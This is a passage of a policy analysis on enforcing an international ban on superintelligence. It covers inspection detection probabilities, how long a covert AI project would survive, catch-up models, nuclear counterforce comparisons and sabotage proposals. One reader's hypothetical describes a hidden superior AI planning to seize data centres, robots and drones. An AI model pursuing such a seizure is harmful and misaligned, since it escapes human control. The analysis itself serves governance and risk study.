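| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days |
| Pure or mixed unirradiated compounds of these materials | 1 to 3 weeks |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3 to 12 months |

These times assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. Inspectors use them to decide how often to return.

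When inspectors measure a random sample of containers, they commonly choose a low, medium or high level of verification, meaning a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of selecting at least one container the operator has tampered with. The chance of detection can be lower because the instrument may miss the tampering. If the sample has a 90% chance of including one tampered container, and the instrument detects tampering 80% of the time, the combined chance is 72%. Even the 20% level could deter a state if the penalty was more than four times the gain.

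Large plants are hard to monitor because even a small percentage error in measurement can amount to a lot of material. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its accounts have a standard error of 0.5%, or 40 kg. If inspectors raise an alarm only when more than 80 kg seems to be missing, they will raise a false alarm 2.3% of the time when nothing is missing. If one significant quantity (8 kg) is missing, they will raise an alarm only 3.6% of the time. Inspectors therefore need cameras and seals as well as accounts, and an enforcer that counts chips would need some equivalent.

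The glossary's percentages apply to samples of material that a state has declared, so they don't give the chance of finding a secret plant. A significant quantity for AI would also keep shrinking as algorithms improved, whereas the IAEA can plan around 8 kg of plutonium without expecting the amount a bomb needs to fall to a ninth of that in two years.

### "Adequate" and "effective"

American governments have described the verification they want as either "adequate" or "effective." In the 1970s, Woolf explains, a treaty was "adequately verifiable" if the United States had high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. The Reagan administration wanted "effective" verification, which also covered smaller violations that called for a political response. It thought the Soviet Union would break rules even when this brought no military advantage,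 and that tolerating such violations would be harmful. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, from the 1980s, instead took "effective" to mean that verification would emphasize on-site inspection.

In practice the two standards were similar. Woolf quotes Paul Nitze, a senior arms negotiator, who told the Senate in 1988 that a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles gave him "not perfect confidence, but high confidence". *Why Not Nuclear Disarmament?* (Ford 2010) adds that Secretary of State James Baker later widened Nitze's test to include patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk.

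For AI, the adequate standard would let an enforcer tolerate a few hidden clusters of 20 chips as long as it could find anything big enough to be dangerous. The effective standard would require it to look for the small clusters as well.

### Who decides what is enough

The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* distinguishes monitoring, which gathers data, from verification, which is a political judgment about whether a state is complying. Engineers can estimate that a search has a 90% chance of detection, but they can't determine whether 90% is enough.

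Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, argues that deciding how much error to accept is a political problem in its own right. Negotiators agreed on verification when the important players at home and abroad wanted a treaty and thought that workable checks wouldn't be too burdensome. Players who didn't want significant arms control exploited the real difficulties of verification to block it. Gallagher's history ends with the Reagan administration announcing that a complete test ban wasn't a priority even if satisfactory verification were possible, so better seismographs alone wouldn't have won that administration's support.

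One dispute was about muffling a nuclear test by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. Daley explains that the effect was real but that its importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as reason enough to reject the ban, while supporters stressed how hard the trick would be and what a state would risk by trying it. Van Der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The politics of verification*, found a similar misuse of technical arguments in US–Soviet talks between 1982 and 1990 about two other testing treaties, which the two countries had observed since 1977 without ratifying.

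Supporters of agreements have exaggerated too. *Verification*, a book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), criticises enthusiasts who claimed that satellites could read car licence plates, as well as alarmists who invented bizarre evasion scenarios. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* describes a later debate about banning the production of material for nuclear weapons, in which hawks feared that officials would call any half-measure "effective" and arms control supporters dismissed the Bush administration's doubts as political.

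Ford replies that the acceptable error depends on the stakes. A 2010 treaty allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads each. If Russia had secretly kept 16 more, about 1%, the military balance would hardly have changed. In a world where everyone else had given up nuclear weapons, the same 16 could give their owner enormous power. A ban on all nuclear weapons would therefore need a margin of error close to zero, unless something else limited what a cheat could do with its first few bombs.

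A ban on superintelligence resembles the disarmed world more than the treaty, because one successful project might be decisive. If an enforcer would accept a 1% chance that it has missed an ordinary violation, it might reasonably accept only 0.01% for one that was 100 times as harmful. If it starts with a 20% suspicion, a search that finds nothing would lower the suspicion to 0.01% only if the search had a 99.96% chance of detecting a violation, compared with 96% for the ordinary case. Nothing in the record of arms control suggests that anyone could achieve this for hidden sites.

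Gallagher's argument and Ford's are compatible. High stakes justify a stricter standard, but they also give opponents of an agreement a respectable reason to demand an impossible one. The demand should be judged by whether it leads to better verification or to no agreement. Suppose that without an agreement there is a 50% chance that somebody builds a dangerous system. With one, a rival has a 20% chance of cheating and inspectors would catch it 80% of the time, which leaves a 4% chance of undetected cheating. A government that rejects the agreement because it insists on 1% is accepting the 50% risk instead. That would make sense only if a system built secretly were more than 12 times as harmful as one built openly, for example because everybody else had stopped work and couldn't respond.

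Governments could at least be open about the choice. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) advised American officials to admit when effective verification was unattainable, and to pursue the agreement anyway if it served the national interest. For AI, Daley wants negotiators to agree beforehand how large a hidden training run the regime must detect, with what probability and how quickly. Independent teams would test claims about evasion against scenarios agreed in advance and publish the range of uncertainty, while a trusted panel handled the sensitive details. A government could still reject the result, but would find it harder to invent a new technical objection each time a deal came close.

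Ford also suggests two ways to make a larger error tolerable. Missile defences could reduce the threat from a small hidden arsenal, and former nuclear powers could keep the ability to rebuild their weapons quickly. An AI enforcer might similarly invest in defences against hostile AI systems, or keep its chips and researchers ready to resume work if it found a violation. A missed project would then be less likely to be decisive, so the enforcer could accept a lower detection probability. Both precautions depend on the enforcer's strength in AI, so a larger margin can partly make up for a weaker search.

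## How far a hidden project gets before it is found

Missing a covert project doesn't by itself defeat the enforcer. The project also has to reach a dangerous capability before anyone finds and stops it, and while that capability still exceeds what the enforcer can handle. A slow search is therefore good enough against a slower project. The enforcer stops the project in time if:

time to detect + time to respond < time to develop

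If the enforcer has a 25% chance of finding a given project each year, 75% of such projects stay hidden for one year, but only about 6% stay hidden for ten.

| Chance of discovery each year | Survive 1 year | Survive 5 years | Survive 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 25% | 75% | 24% | 6% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |

Response time matters most against fast projects. If the enforcer needs a year to act on a discovery, the share of two-year projects that succeed rises from 56% to 75%, and every one-year project succeeds. For ten-year projects, the share rises only from 5.6% to 7.5%.

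The table assumes that a project that has stayed hidden for nine years is as easy to find as a new one. Suppose instead that half of all projects are careless, with a 45% chance of discovery each year, and half are careful, with a 5% chance. The average in the first year is still 25%, but 30% of projects survive ten years, nearly all of them careful.

### More than a decade on half a million chips

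*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project scenario that presents Plan A, gives the best-known estimate of a covert project's speed. In one branch, China hides about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research.

One reader could not understand why the hidden project would need more than ten years to do one year of work, especially when Plan A makes everyone else publish their research. By the reader's account, the pause takes full effect in early 2030, when an unrestricted race would have produced superintelligence within about a year, but the covert project doesn't produce it until about 2044.

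In the scenario, the hidden project progresses slowly because computing power is a key driver of progress and the project has very little of it. It has 500,000 H100-equivalents, a two-hundredth of the 100 million doing research in the open. Extra chips bring diminishing returns, so the project is less than 200 times slower. Gan assumes that quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research, which fits Parrack's estimate that 3.5 times the computing power makes research 1.9 times as fast. By that rule, the hidden project needs about 14 years to do what open research does in one. Such slow progress is therefore plausible for a project with a fixed stock of chips and no outside help.

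The next table applies the rule to other hidden stocks, with a 25% chance of discovery each year.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to do one year of open research | Projects that survive that long |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32 years | 0.01% |
| 500,000 | 14 years | 2% |
| 1.5 million | 8 years | 10% |
| 5 million | 4½ years | 28% |

Larger projects would probably be easier to find, so the entries at the bottom of the last column are too pessimistic for the enforcer. But the group's own median for what China could divert is 1.5 million, which would bring the estimate below a decade.

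Astral Codex Ten also says that a hidden project with 1.5% of the computing power would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion, the point at which AI rapidly improves itself. If the 1.5% is a share of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents, the project has 3 million and would need less than six years under the simple rule. If it is a share of China's chips, and China owns a tenth of the world's total, the project has 300,000 and would need about 18 years.

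Chips also wear out. Another reader thought most would fail after about five years of use, which would badly hurt a project that couldn't replace them. If half the chips failed every five years, the project's research speed would halve every ten years, and the 14 years of work would take more than 50.

Slowness is only part of the AI Futures Project's argument. In its scenario, governments are very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, because they have reliable lie detectors and can audit AI systems without exposing private data. One author puts the chance of such lie detectors at about two-thirds in a world like the scenario's. Even without these tools, the AI Futures Project thinks somebody would very likely detect a project of that size, though it is less sure.

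### Ideas that leak to the hidden project

The estimate of 14 years assumes that the hidden project learns nothing from anyone else, but in practice ideas spread much more easily than chips. A Plan A author writes in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a forum post from the AI Futures Project, "Algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't". Under Plan A, governments therefore hold back progress in algorithms, and AI developed in the open improves mainly through more computing power.

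How far a hidden project gets depends heavily on how well research bans slow algorithmic progress. This rough estimate treats better algorithms as extra chips for a hidden project with 500,000 H100-equivalents. If algorithms improve by 50% a year, the rate Rahman assumed under MIRI's research ban, the project needs just under seven years, instead of 14, to do a year's worth of open research. If they improve threefold a year, the historical rate, it needs about four. At a 25% yearly chance of discovery, the share of projects that survive long enough rises from 2% to 15% at the slower rate of improvement and 32% at the faster one.

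Plan A's publication rule seems to help the hidden project, which can read everything published. The AI Futures Project accepts this because companies have less reason to pay for discoveries they can't keep to themselves. Critics doubt that the rule would slow research much. One pointed out that Google gave away the transformer design and that researchers have often published important advances freely. The critic wants governments to punish the sharing of new methods. An author replied that such a ban would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, but was open to it if the political will existed.

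Another commenter reported that Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, had conceded on a podcast that slowing algorithmic progress would depend mostly on regulation. Another critic doubted that regulators could slow progress by more than a factor of two. The critic imagined an Indian company publishing too little about a new training method, and foreign companies copying it before the American regulator finishes its inquiries. The critic would rather control chips and factories, because they are physical objects.

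Keeping an extremely efficient method from the public would stop a criminal group from using it, but not the rival government that worries the enforcer most. If Chinese officials worked inside American laboratories and Americans worked inside Chinese ones, both governments would learn of the method even if nobody published it. A commenter noted that these two governments are also the ones best able to build large covert projects.

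The damage from a leak also depends on the idea. One participant estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing, so most published ideas might be of little use to a small project. But one exception could matter a great deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, quotes a passage from the scenario in which a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job from relatively little data. The scenario calls this "a huge gift" to any covert projects. Banning the method in open laboratories would not remove it from the published record, and a hidden team might rediscover it anyway.

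*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* sorts its 28 mechanisms into four groups, and only one group is aimed at covert projects. The other three cover declared organisations, declared chips and the general spread of dangerous knowledge. They could still slow a hidden project by leaving it with fewer ideas to copy.

### Catching up with a leader that has stopped

Gan's model of a follower and a halted leader describes a different race. The follower doesn't have to reach superintelligence, only the level at which the leader stopped. If its own research proceeds at a constant speed, the time it needs to catch up is:

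T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

G is the capability gap when the leader halts, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that leaked ideas close each month. If leaked ideas initially contribute about four times as much progress as the follower's own research, a six-month lead lasts twelve months.

In the full model, computing power doubles every six months, and better AI makes research faster. The model covers progress from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With the same computing power, research is ten times as fast at the upper level as at the lower one. The six-month lead and the twelve-month catch-up are inputs based on the AI Futures Project's judgement, so the model isn't independent evidence for them.

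During a pause, the leader can restart with its lead intact only if detecting a follower's covert project and responding to it take less time in total than the follower needs to catch up. As computing power grows, that catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months a year later. If inspectors can reliably discover cheating within ten months, that is fast enough on the first day of the pause, but a year later the follower would overtake the leader before inspectors found anything.

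The follower's computing power has an even larger effect. If it has as much as the leader but is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. It relies entirely on its own research, which doesn't slow down as the gap closes. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, because the required rate of discovery is inversely proportional to the time available.

Gan measures monitoring by the average time it takes to discover a violation. In the main example, an average of 31 months is enough to deter cheating, even though the follower needs only 12 months to catch up. The follower values continued cooperation at 2.5, a successful breakout at 3.2, and an open race at 1.0, so a 32% chance of discovery within those 12 months makes cheating worth no more than complying. But a follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, so this level of monitoring would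 be far too weak against a rival that no penalty deters.

Gan's model is a better fit for a country whose whole AI programme breaks an agreement than for a small hidden site, because the model's secret programme benefits from the country's growing stock of chips. If inspectors controlled every new chip, a project with only its original hidden stock wouldn't speed up in this way, though it could still benefit from leaked ideas. In the main example, the follower's own research is only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's computing power would allow, and most of its initial progress comes from leaks.

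A follower can also overtake a frozen leader and still lose the race. If the follower cheats from the start of a 36-month pause and nobody responds, it passes the leader's frozen level, but the leader restarts on schedule and reaches the upper level first, in month 39.6. The breakout is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for instance in a military attack.

### A longer lead in exchange for slower discovery

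An enforcer can take longer to find hidden projects if it has more time before a rival catches up. The next table uses Gan's payoffs for the deterrence column and assumes that the enforcer can respond immediately. The last column shows how quickly, on average, the enforcer must find projects to catch 90% of them in time.

| Time until the rival catches up | Average time to discovery that deters | Average time to discovery that catches 90% |
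|---|---|---|
| 4.4 months | 11 months | 1.9 months |
| 6 months | 16 months | 2.6 months |
| 12 months | 31 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 63 months | 10.4 months |

Doubling the catch-up time lets the enforcer take twice as long to discover a project. An enforcer that can't improve its inspections can therefore try to lengthen the catch-up time. In Gan's main example, halving the rate at which ideas leak extends it from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter extends it to 13.5. Better security at the leading laboratories might give the enforcer almost three more months. Plan A's publication rule would give up that gain in return for open scrutiny and less incentive to race.

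A lead in computing power can partly replace a lead in time. Ignoring leaks, Gan calculates the smallest lead that would make an agreement possible at the start, given the assumed payoffs and cost of monitoring. It is 11.6 months against a rival with equal computing power, 7.3 against one with half as much, and 4.9 against one with a quarter. Gan's formula gives about three months against a rival with a ninth as much, which is Parrack's estimate for China. Parrack puts the present American lead at a few months and *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts it at perhaps eight, so it may already be long enough. Different payoffs could easily change the answer, but the calculation shows why a lead in months alone is a poor measure of an enforcer's margin.

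The leader could also slow down instead of stopping. In the model, it stays ahead if it keeps spending about 0.86% of its computing power on capability research, because the follower's research is so slow. But the lead could then shrink until the leader had almost no time to respond to a secret advance, so a leader that needs time to respond must keep a larger lead.

### Finding it is not stopping it

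Deciding how to respond to a hidden project can take longer than the inspection. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no agreed procedure for making that decision. The United States and China could each destroy the other's data centres, but short of that, their leaders would have to bargain and threaten. The review contrasts this with nuclear war, where radar stations can detect missiles in flight and each side knows what the other can see. The evidence of a dangerous AI project might instead be the opinion of a panel of experts who often disagree.

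Plan A replies that how much structure to propose was debated and that a better structure would be welcome. It says research transparency and the mutual threat to data centres would improve on the present situation, even if governments have to settle each case as it comes. That may be right, but settling each case uses up the time that the lead provides.

In Gan's example, an agreement stays workable for 18.9 months with no delay in responding, 14.8 months with a one-month delay, and 10.9 months with a two-month delay. Delay does more harm against a strong rival, because two months is nearly half of the 4.4 months that a follower with equal computing power needs to catch up, but only a sixth of the time that the follower in the main example needs.

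An enforcer could prepare some of its response before it finds anything. Governments might agree in advance which evidence would trigger a visit, a shutdown or a return to development. This costs far less than finding every site sooner, and responding a month faster gains as much time as finding a project a month earlier.

### When everyone else has stopped

Strict limits on open development slow a hidden project by giving it less to copy, but they also lower the level of capability it needs to surpass everyone else. Suppose a covert project takes ten years to match top human experts. Under Plan A, the rest of the world would already have reached that level and would have far more chips to run its AI on. Under a complete halt, the hidden project would have the only such system.

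When a reader of *AI 2040* proposed destroying most AI chips and the factories that make them, one of its authors thought that 100,000 hidden chims would bring little strategic advantage under Plan A but might bring a lot under such a shutdown. In the author's example, governments still can't agree in 2040 on how to restart AI development, and a covert project has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient than in 2030. The project is a few years from automating AI research and could then reach superintelligence within a few more. The author still considered the shutdown plausibly as good as Plan A or better, and didn't think the outcome was obvious either way.

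The reader was less afraid of covert projects if governments had destroyed their own chip factories, because that would show they were frightened of AI and so might not want to cheat. The reader thought spies had an over 70% chance of uncovering a covert project, and expected other countries to bomb it. Even if a project succeeded, there would be few robots and little computing power for it to seize. It would have to build an industry first, and others would notice. Under Plan A, by contrast, a superior hidden AI could plan to seize some of the world's huge data centres and use the robots and drones that already existed.

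This is a good argument against treating the hidden project's share of the world's chips as the only measure of danger. A large open AI industry can defend itself against a small rival, but it also gives that rival more to capture. The reader's claim about motives is weaker. Another commenter replied that each government could still gain power by secretly building an AI slightly better than the treaty allowed. Fear of AI might lead governments to agree on a lower limit, but it wouldn't remove the temptation to exceed it. The reader answered that countries sometimes keep commitments even when they would gain by breaking them.

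Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, describes a related danger in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). If an agreement collapses after years of growth in computing power, the parties could resume the race with 10 or even 100 times as much of it. If quadrupling computing power doubles research speed, they would advance about 3 or 10 times as fast. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, calls this unused capacity "dry tinder". Kokotajlo wants the new data centres to be destroyed if the agreement fails, so that the race would restart from roughly where it stopped.

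The extra capacity also gives an enforcer a reserve of monitored chips. If it discovers a covert project that is almost finished, a large reserve might let it restart its own AI development and stay ahead. Destroying those chips would slow a general race but leave the enforcer with less to use against a project it can't locate. How many chips to keep therefore depends on whether the enforcer fears a hidden project more than a renewed race that includes itself.

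### Starting after AI can do the research

All these estimates get worse for the enforcer if the agreement begins late. In *Additional research for Plan A*, one author calls covert projects "much more worrying" if the agreement starts once AI has automated coding, or later. The same author thinks that starting a year before that point, as the Plan A scenario does, looks very good, and that starting earlier looks better.

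The later an agreement takes effect, the less research a hidden project has left to do. In Gan's model, the advance from automated machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses scientists in every field takes 18 months at full speed, with about 15 months for the first half of the capability scale and about three for the second. Part of this acceleration comes from faster chips. Without that effect, about a quarter of the research effort remains at the halfway point. A hidden project with a fixed stock of chips would therefore need about three and a half years if it started from the halfway point, compared with 14 years from the beginning.

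At a 25% yearly chance of discovery, 2% of projects survive 14 years, but 38% survive three and a half. Automation would probably also reduce the chance of discovery, since a project that uses AI researchers needs fewer people who might talk. If that cut the yearly chance to 10%, about 70% of projects would survive the three and a half years they need. Starting the agreement 15 months later would have turned a project that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds. These figures leave out the chips that a rival could divert during the delay.

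There may be little time left to reach an agreement before AI research is automated. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that his median estimate for full automation was the end of 2028, and the agreement in the Plan A scenario comes in 2029. If his median is right, a project that hid from that agreement could start with AI researchers as capable as those in the open laboratories, provided it had obtained copies of them before the pause. Its smaller stock of chips would still slow it down, but an enforcer could no longer count on having a decade to find it.

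## Comparing enforcement with military dominance

A state that wants to disarm a nuclear-armed rival also has to find every weapon, while the rival succeeds if even one survives. According to *Current status*, a page that tracks Russian nuclear forces, Russia had 13 operational missile submarines and 198 road-mobile missile launchers in January 2026. If an attacker had an independent 99% chance of finding and destroying each one, its chance of destroying all 211 would be only 12%. To have a 95% chance of destroying them all, it would need a 99.98% chance for each. A single surviving submarine would carry about 42 warheads on average.

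In practice the discoveries wouldn't be independent. A sensor that revealed one submarine would probably reveal others of the same class, which helps the attacker, but a trick that fooled the sensor would hide the whole class.

The attacker could also try to cut the rival's leaders off from their forces. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who write about AI and nuclear deterrence, explain that states have prepared for this. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation if the country no longer exists, and the Soviet Union built a system to retaliate automatically if an attack destroyed its leadership.

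### Silos are exposed, but moving weapons still hide

Disarming strikes have nevertheless become easier. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimate in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (Belfer Center, 2017) that an American submarine-launched warhead had a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90% chance today. One warhead aimed at each of 200 silos would have left about 182 intact in 1985 and would leave about 20 now. Three of today's warheads per silo would have an 82% chance of destroying all 200, if the warheads fail independently. Ludvik (2017) explains in *Article Review 88* that greater accuracy also makes it practical to aim several warheads at one silo, because stray explosions no longer destroy the warheads that follow.

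Lieber and Press think that mobility and concealment are losing their value too. In 1991 the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles, but radar satellites, drones and ground sensors have improved since then. At times during the Cold War, the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine. Lieber and Press still call finding mobile forces a major challenge.

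Their critics focus on this part of the argument. Ludvik points out that Lieber and Press studied how well sensors could cover North Korea's roads, and that they admit the results don't carry over to countries as big as Russia and China. The submarine evidence is from the Cold War, because current capabilities are secret. Snyder and Pelopidas object more sharply in *Correspondence* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019) that Lieber and Press give no technically valid basis for doubting that American submarines would survive. That objection matters less to an American attacker, which would be hunting Russian and Chinese submarines.

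China has fewer weapons to find. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that it has about 620 warheads. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that China has about 28 launchers for the DF-41, a mobile missile, based on the garages at the launchers' bases. Chinese submarines patrol continuously with nuclear weapons, but their missiles can't reach the continental United States from their usual waters, according to *Chinese Nuclear Weapons, 2025* (Federation of American Scientists, 2025). An American attacker could therefore suffer more harm from missing a mobile launcher than from missing a submarine.

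A surprise attack would also be much easier than an attack on a rival that expected one. Pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russian and Chinese launchers stay in their garrisons in peacetime, so tracking them becomes difficult mainly after they disperse.

### Whether AI could find them

Winter-Levy describes how AI might help the attacker. AI could combine sonar, magnetic readings, satellite radar and intercepted signals, and pick out faint patterns that human analysts miss. Against mobile launchers, it might shrink by orders of magnitude the area the attacker has to search and bombard.

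Recent studies of submarines predict a much smaller effect. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. Only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens for the sounds a submarine makes, improved detection, and it did so gradually. Sanchez thinks a serious threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects Chinese, Russian and American submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. New sensors are easier to install and maintain near home than across a distant ocean, so they help a navy protect its own submarines more than hunt another country's.

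Land-based launchers have cheap defences. Lalwani mentions netting over roads and decoy vehicles, and *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (MacDonald, 2023) finds that simple changes in how crews operate can keep mobile missiles safe today. A state doesn't need AI as good as its rival's for any of this. AI may even make hiding easier. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites Edward Geist's argument that AI could improve military deception and so preserve deterrence.

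Pimpale (2026) replies in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that disarming strikes have been too expensive rather than physically impossible. Pimpale suggests that AI could cut the cost of designing and making military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. The leader could then afford satellites that use radar and lasers to look for submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of missile interceptors in orbit.

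Pimpale's own example relies on a hundredfold reduction in price, more than the predicted tenfold reduction. An interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, so the defender loses the spending contest until AI brings the interceptor's price down to $100,000. A tenfold reduction would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile.

Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimate that a space-based defence would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, at an initial cost of tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. The owner would have to keep replacing them as they fell out of orbit, and Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, adds that construction would take three years even by the American government's optimistic estimate,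 and argues that a rival could use that time to build more warheads or sabotage the system.

Disarming Russia or China therefore seems to require a lead measured in years, long enough to build the hardware before the rival can respond. A few months' lead in models would be enough only if AI suddenly began to advance much faster than governments could adapt. Winter-Levy and Lalwani take this possibility seriously, but add that a leader could never test such a strike in advance and would have to risk the country on a system's output indicating that it had found every weapon.

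### Buildings and chips as targets

A hidden AI project is an easier target in most respects, but an enforcer doesn't know how many sites it is looking for.

| | Hidden AI project | Mobile launchers | Missile submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Unknown, from one site to thousands | 198 in Russia | 13 in Russia |
| Movement | None while the chips are running | Short trips between hiding places | Constant when on patrol |
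| Signature | Power use and heat for months or years | A familiar vehicle, often under cover | Faint sound, perhaps a wake |
| Time to find them | Months or years, one site at a time | Minutes or hours, all at once | Minutes or hours, all at once |
| Cost of missing one | A slower project that may still succeed | Up to a few warheads | Dozens of warheads |

The biggest difference is that an attacker must locate all its targets at once, while an enforcer can find them over time. If an attacker can see each Russian launcher 90% of the time, its chance of seeing all 198 at the same moment is about one in a billion, although it could also bombard the areas where it last saw the missing ones. An enforcer with just a 1% chance each day of noticing a stationary data centre has a 97% chance of noticing it within a year, if the daily chances are independent.

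The attacker starts with a fairly good count of the enemy's submarines. If it has located 12 of 13, it knows one is missing and can call off the strike. An enforcer that has found 12 secret data centres can't tell whether there is a thirteenth, except by counting the chips that are unaccounted for.

Partial success is also worth more to an enforcer than to a state seeking military dominance. Destroying 90% of Russia's roughly 1,530 deployed warheads would leave about 150. Winter-Levy says that most academics see little value in this, while American policy has long held that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Seizing 90% of a covert project's chips would cut its research speed to about a third, if quadrupling computing power doubles research speed. This could give the enforcer years to find the rest.

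### Reaching a site, and what the rival does next

An enforcer that has found a data centre needs little military superiority to strike it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. These figures are for the largest supercomputers, though, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that smaller underground sites are simpler to build.

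Retaliation is a harder problem for a state seeking dominance than for an enforcer, because the state must be able to prevent or survive a nuclear response. An enforcer that bombs one data centre needs only to be confident that the rival won't start a nuclear war over it. Since such a war would probably destroy the rival too, the enforcer might reasonably take the risk even if it couldn't disarm the rival.

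That confidence depends on how much the rival values the project. Winter-Levy says that disputes between nuclear powers are decided less by the balance of power than by the "balance of nerves", meaning which side cares more and will take more risk. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength, but can do little to coerce it on issues it cares about. A government that saw advanced AI as essential to its survival might defend its data centres as fiercely as its territory.

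### Keeping it up for years

An enforcer may have to strike more than once. If each strike carries a 5% chance of escalating to nuclear war, ten strikes together carry about a 40% chance. The risk may also change as the campaign continues. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* warns that it is very hard to predict which demand or attack will provoke a nuclear response, since this may depend on domestic politics or a leader's sense of honour.

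Military dominance, like enforcement, has to be sustained. Winter-Levy points to Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the United States had overwhelming technology and lost after years of fighting. A state that disarmed its rival would also have to stop the rival from rearming and from building AI in secret, so it would still face the enforcer's search problem. It could search any building, but only while it controlled the country. Pursuing dominance has drawbacks even if it succeeds. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list several ways AI could undermine nuclear deterrence and treat the resulting instability as a reason not to race.

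Another difficulty is that an enforcer that has stopped its own AI development no longer knows how far a secret project could have got. In its post on covert projects, MIRI discusses a possible remedy, a closely supervised "shadow" project that uses only as many chips as a covert one might have. This would help the enforcer estimate its margin, but the shadow project might itself build something dangerous. MIRI takes no firm position on the idea.

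### Inspection under threat

Inspectors can enter a country only if its government agrees to let them in or is forced to. MIRI uses the term "verification at gunpoint" for a scenario in which a coalition of states that regard superintelligence as a threat to human survival demands that other countries accept monitoring. The coalition would threaten to destroy their AI infrastructure if they refused, even at the risk of military retaliation.

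To threaten a nuclear power, the enforcer may need much of the military dominance that enforcement was supposed to make unnecessary. It can't send inspectors past an army it is afraid to fight. If it finds a secret site by satellite, it can't bomb the site without risking its own cities. If the rival knows this, it can ignore the ultimatum.

An ultimatum also warns the rival, which would move its mobile launchers out of their garrisons and send more submarines to sea. The enforcer would then lose the surprise that a disarming strike depends on. In this respect, coercing a rival could require more military superiority than attacking it without warning.

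A demand for inspections would itself be alarming, because inspectors looking for chips could also find missile launchers. Even a nuclear power with no covert AI project might refuse, fearing that the inspections were preparation for a disarming strike.

MIRI's answer is that leaders who sincerely believed superintelligence would kill everyone would accept enormous risks to stop it, and a rival that knew this might give way without a fight. That could work, since a threat can be frightening even if it isn't certain to be carried out. But the threat would be most convincing to rivals that shared the belief, and they would probably agree to inspections without being threatened. A rival that rejected the belief might think the enforcer was using it as an excuse for conquest.

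History gives little support to the idea that military superiority alone would be enough for enforcement. Ludvik finds that no crisis between a small nuclear power and a great power capable of disarming it has ended in a disarming strike. Conventional forces, allies, geography and moral norms all held the stronger side back. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before China had a deterrent, but did not act. An enforcer could therefore gain a large military advantage and still be unwilling to use it.

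### Sabotage without superiority

Hendrycks and colleagues want to avoid this problem by making the threat mutual. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. Any state that tries to gain dominance through AI, or risks losing control of it, should expect its rivals to sabotage its AI project. They think this already describes the relationship between the AI superpowers.

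The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder that all sides understood in advance. It starts with espionage, then moves to covert interference with training runs, open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and missile strikes. The top rungs are wider hostilities and threats to assets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect missile strikes to be unnecessary in most cases. They also want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would help those states avoid attacking data centres that only serve ordinary customers.

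Sabotage therefore needs little or no lead, but a state can't sabotage a project it doesn't know about. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres, which is much more optimistic than the Federation of American Scientists' assessment of satellite searches. Their own paper classes preparing cyberattacks as "tame", with clear criteria for success, but watching rival AI projects as "wicked", meaning open-ended and never fully solved.

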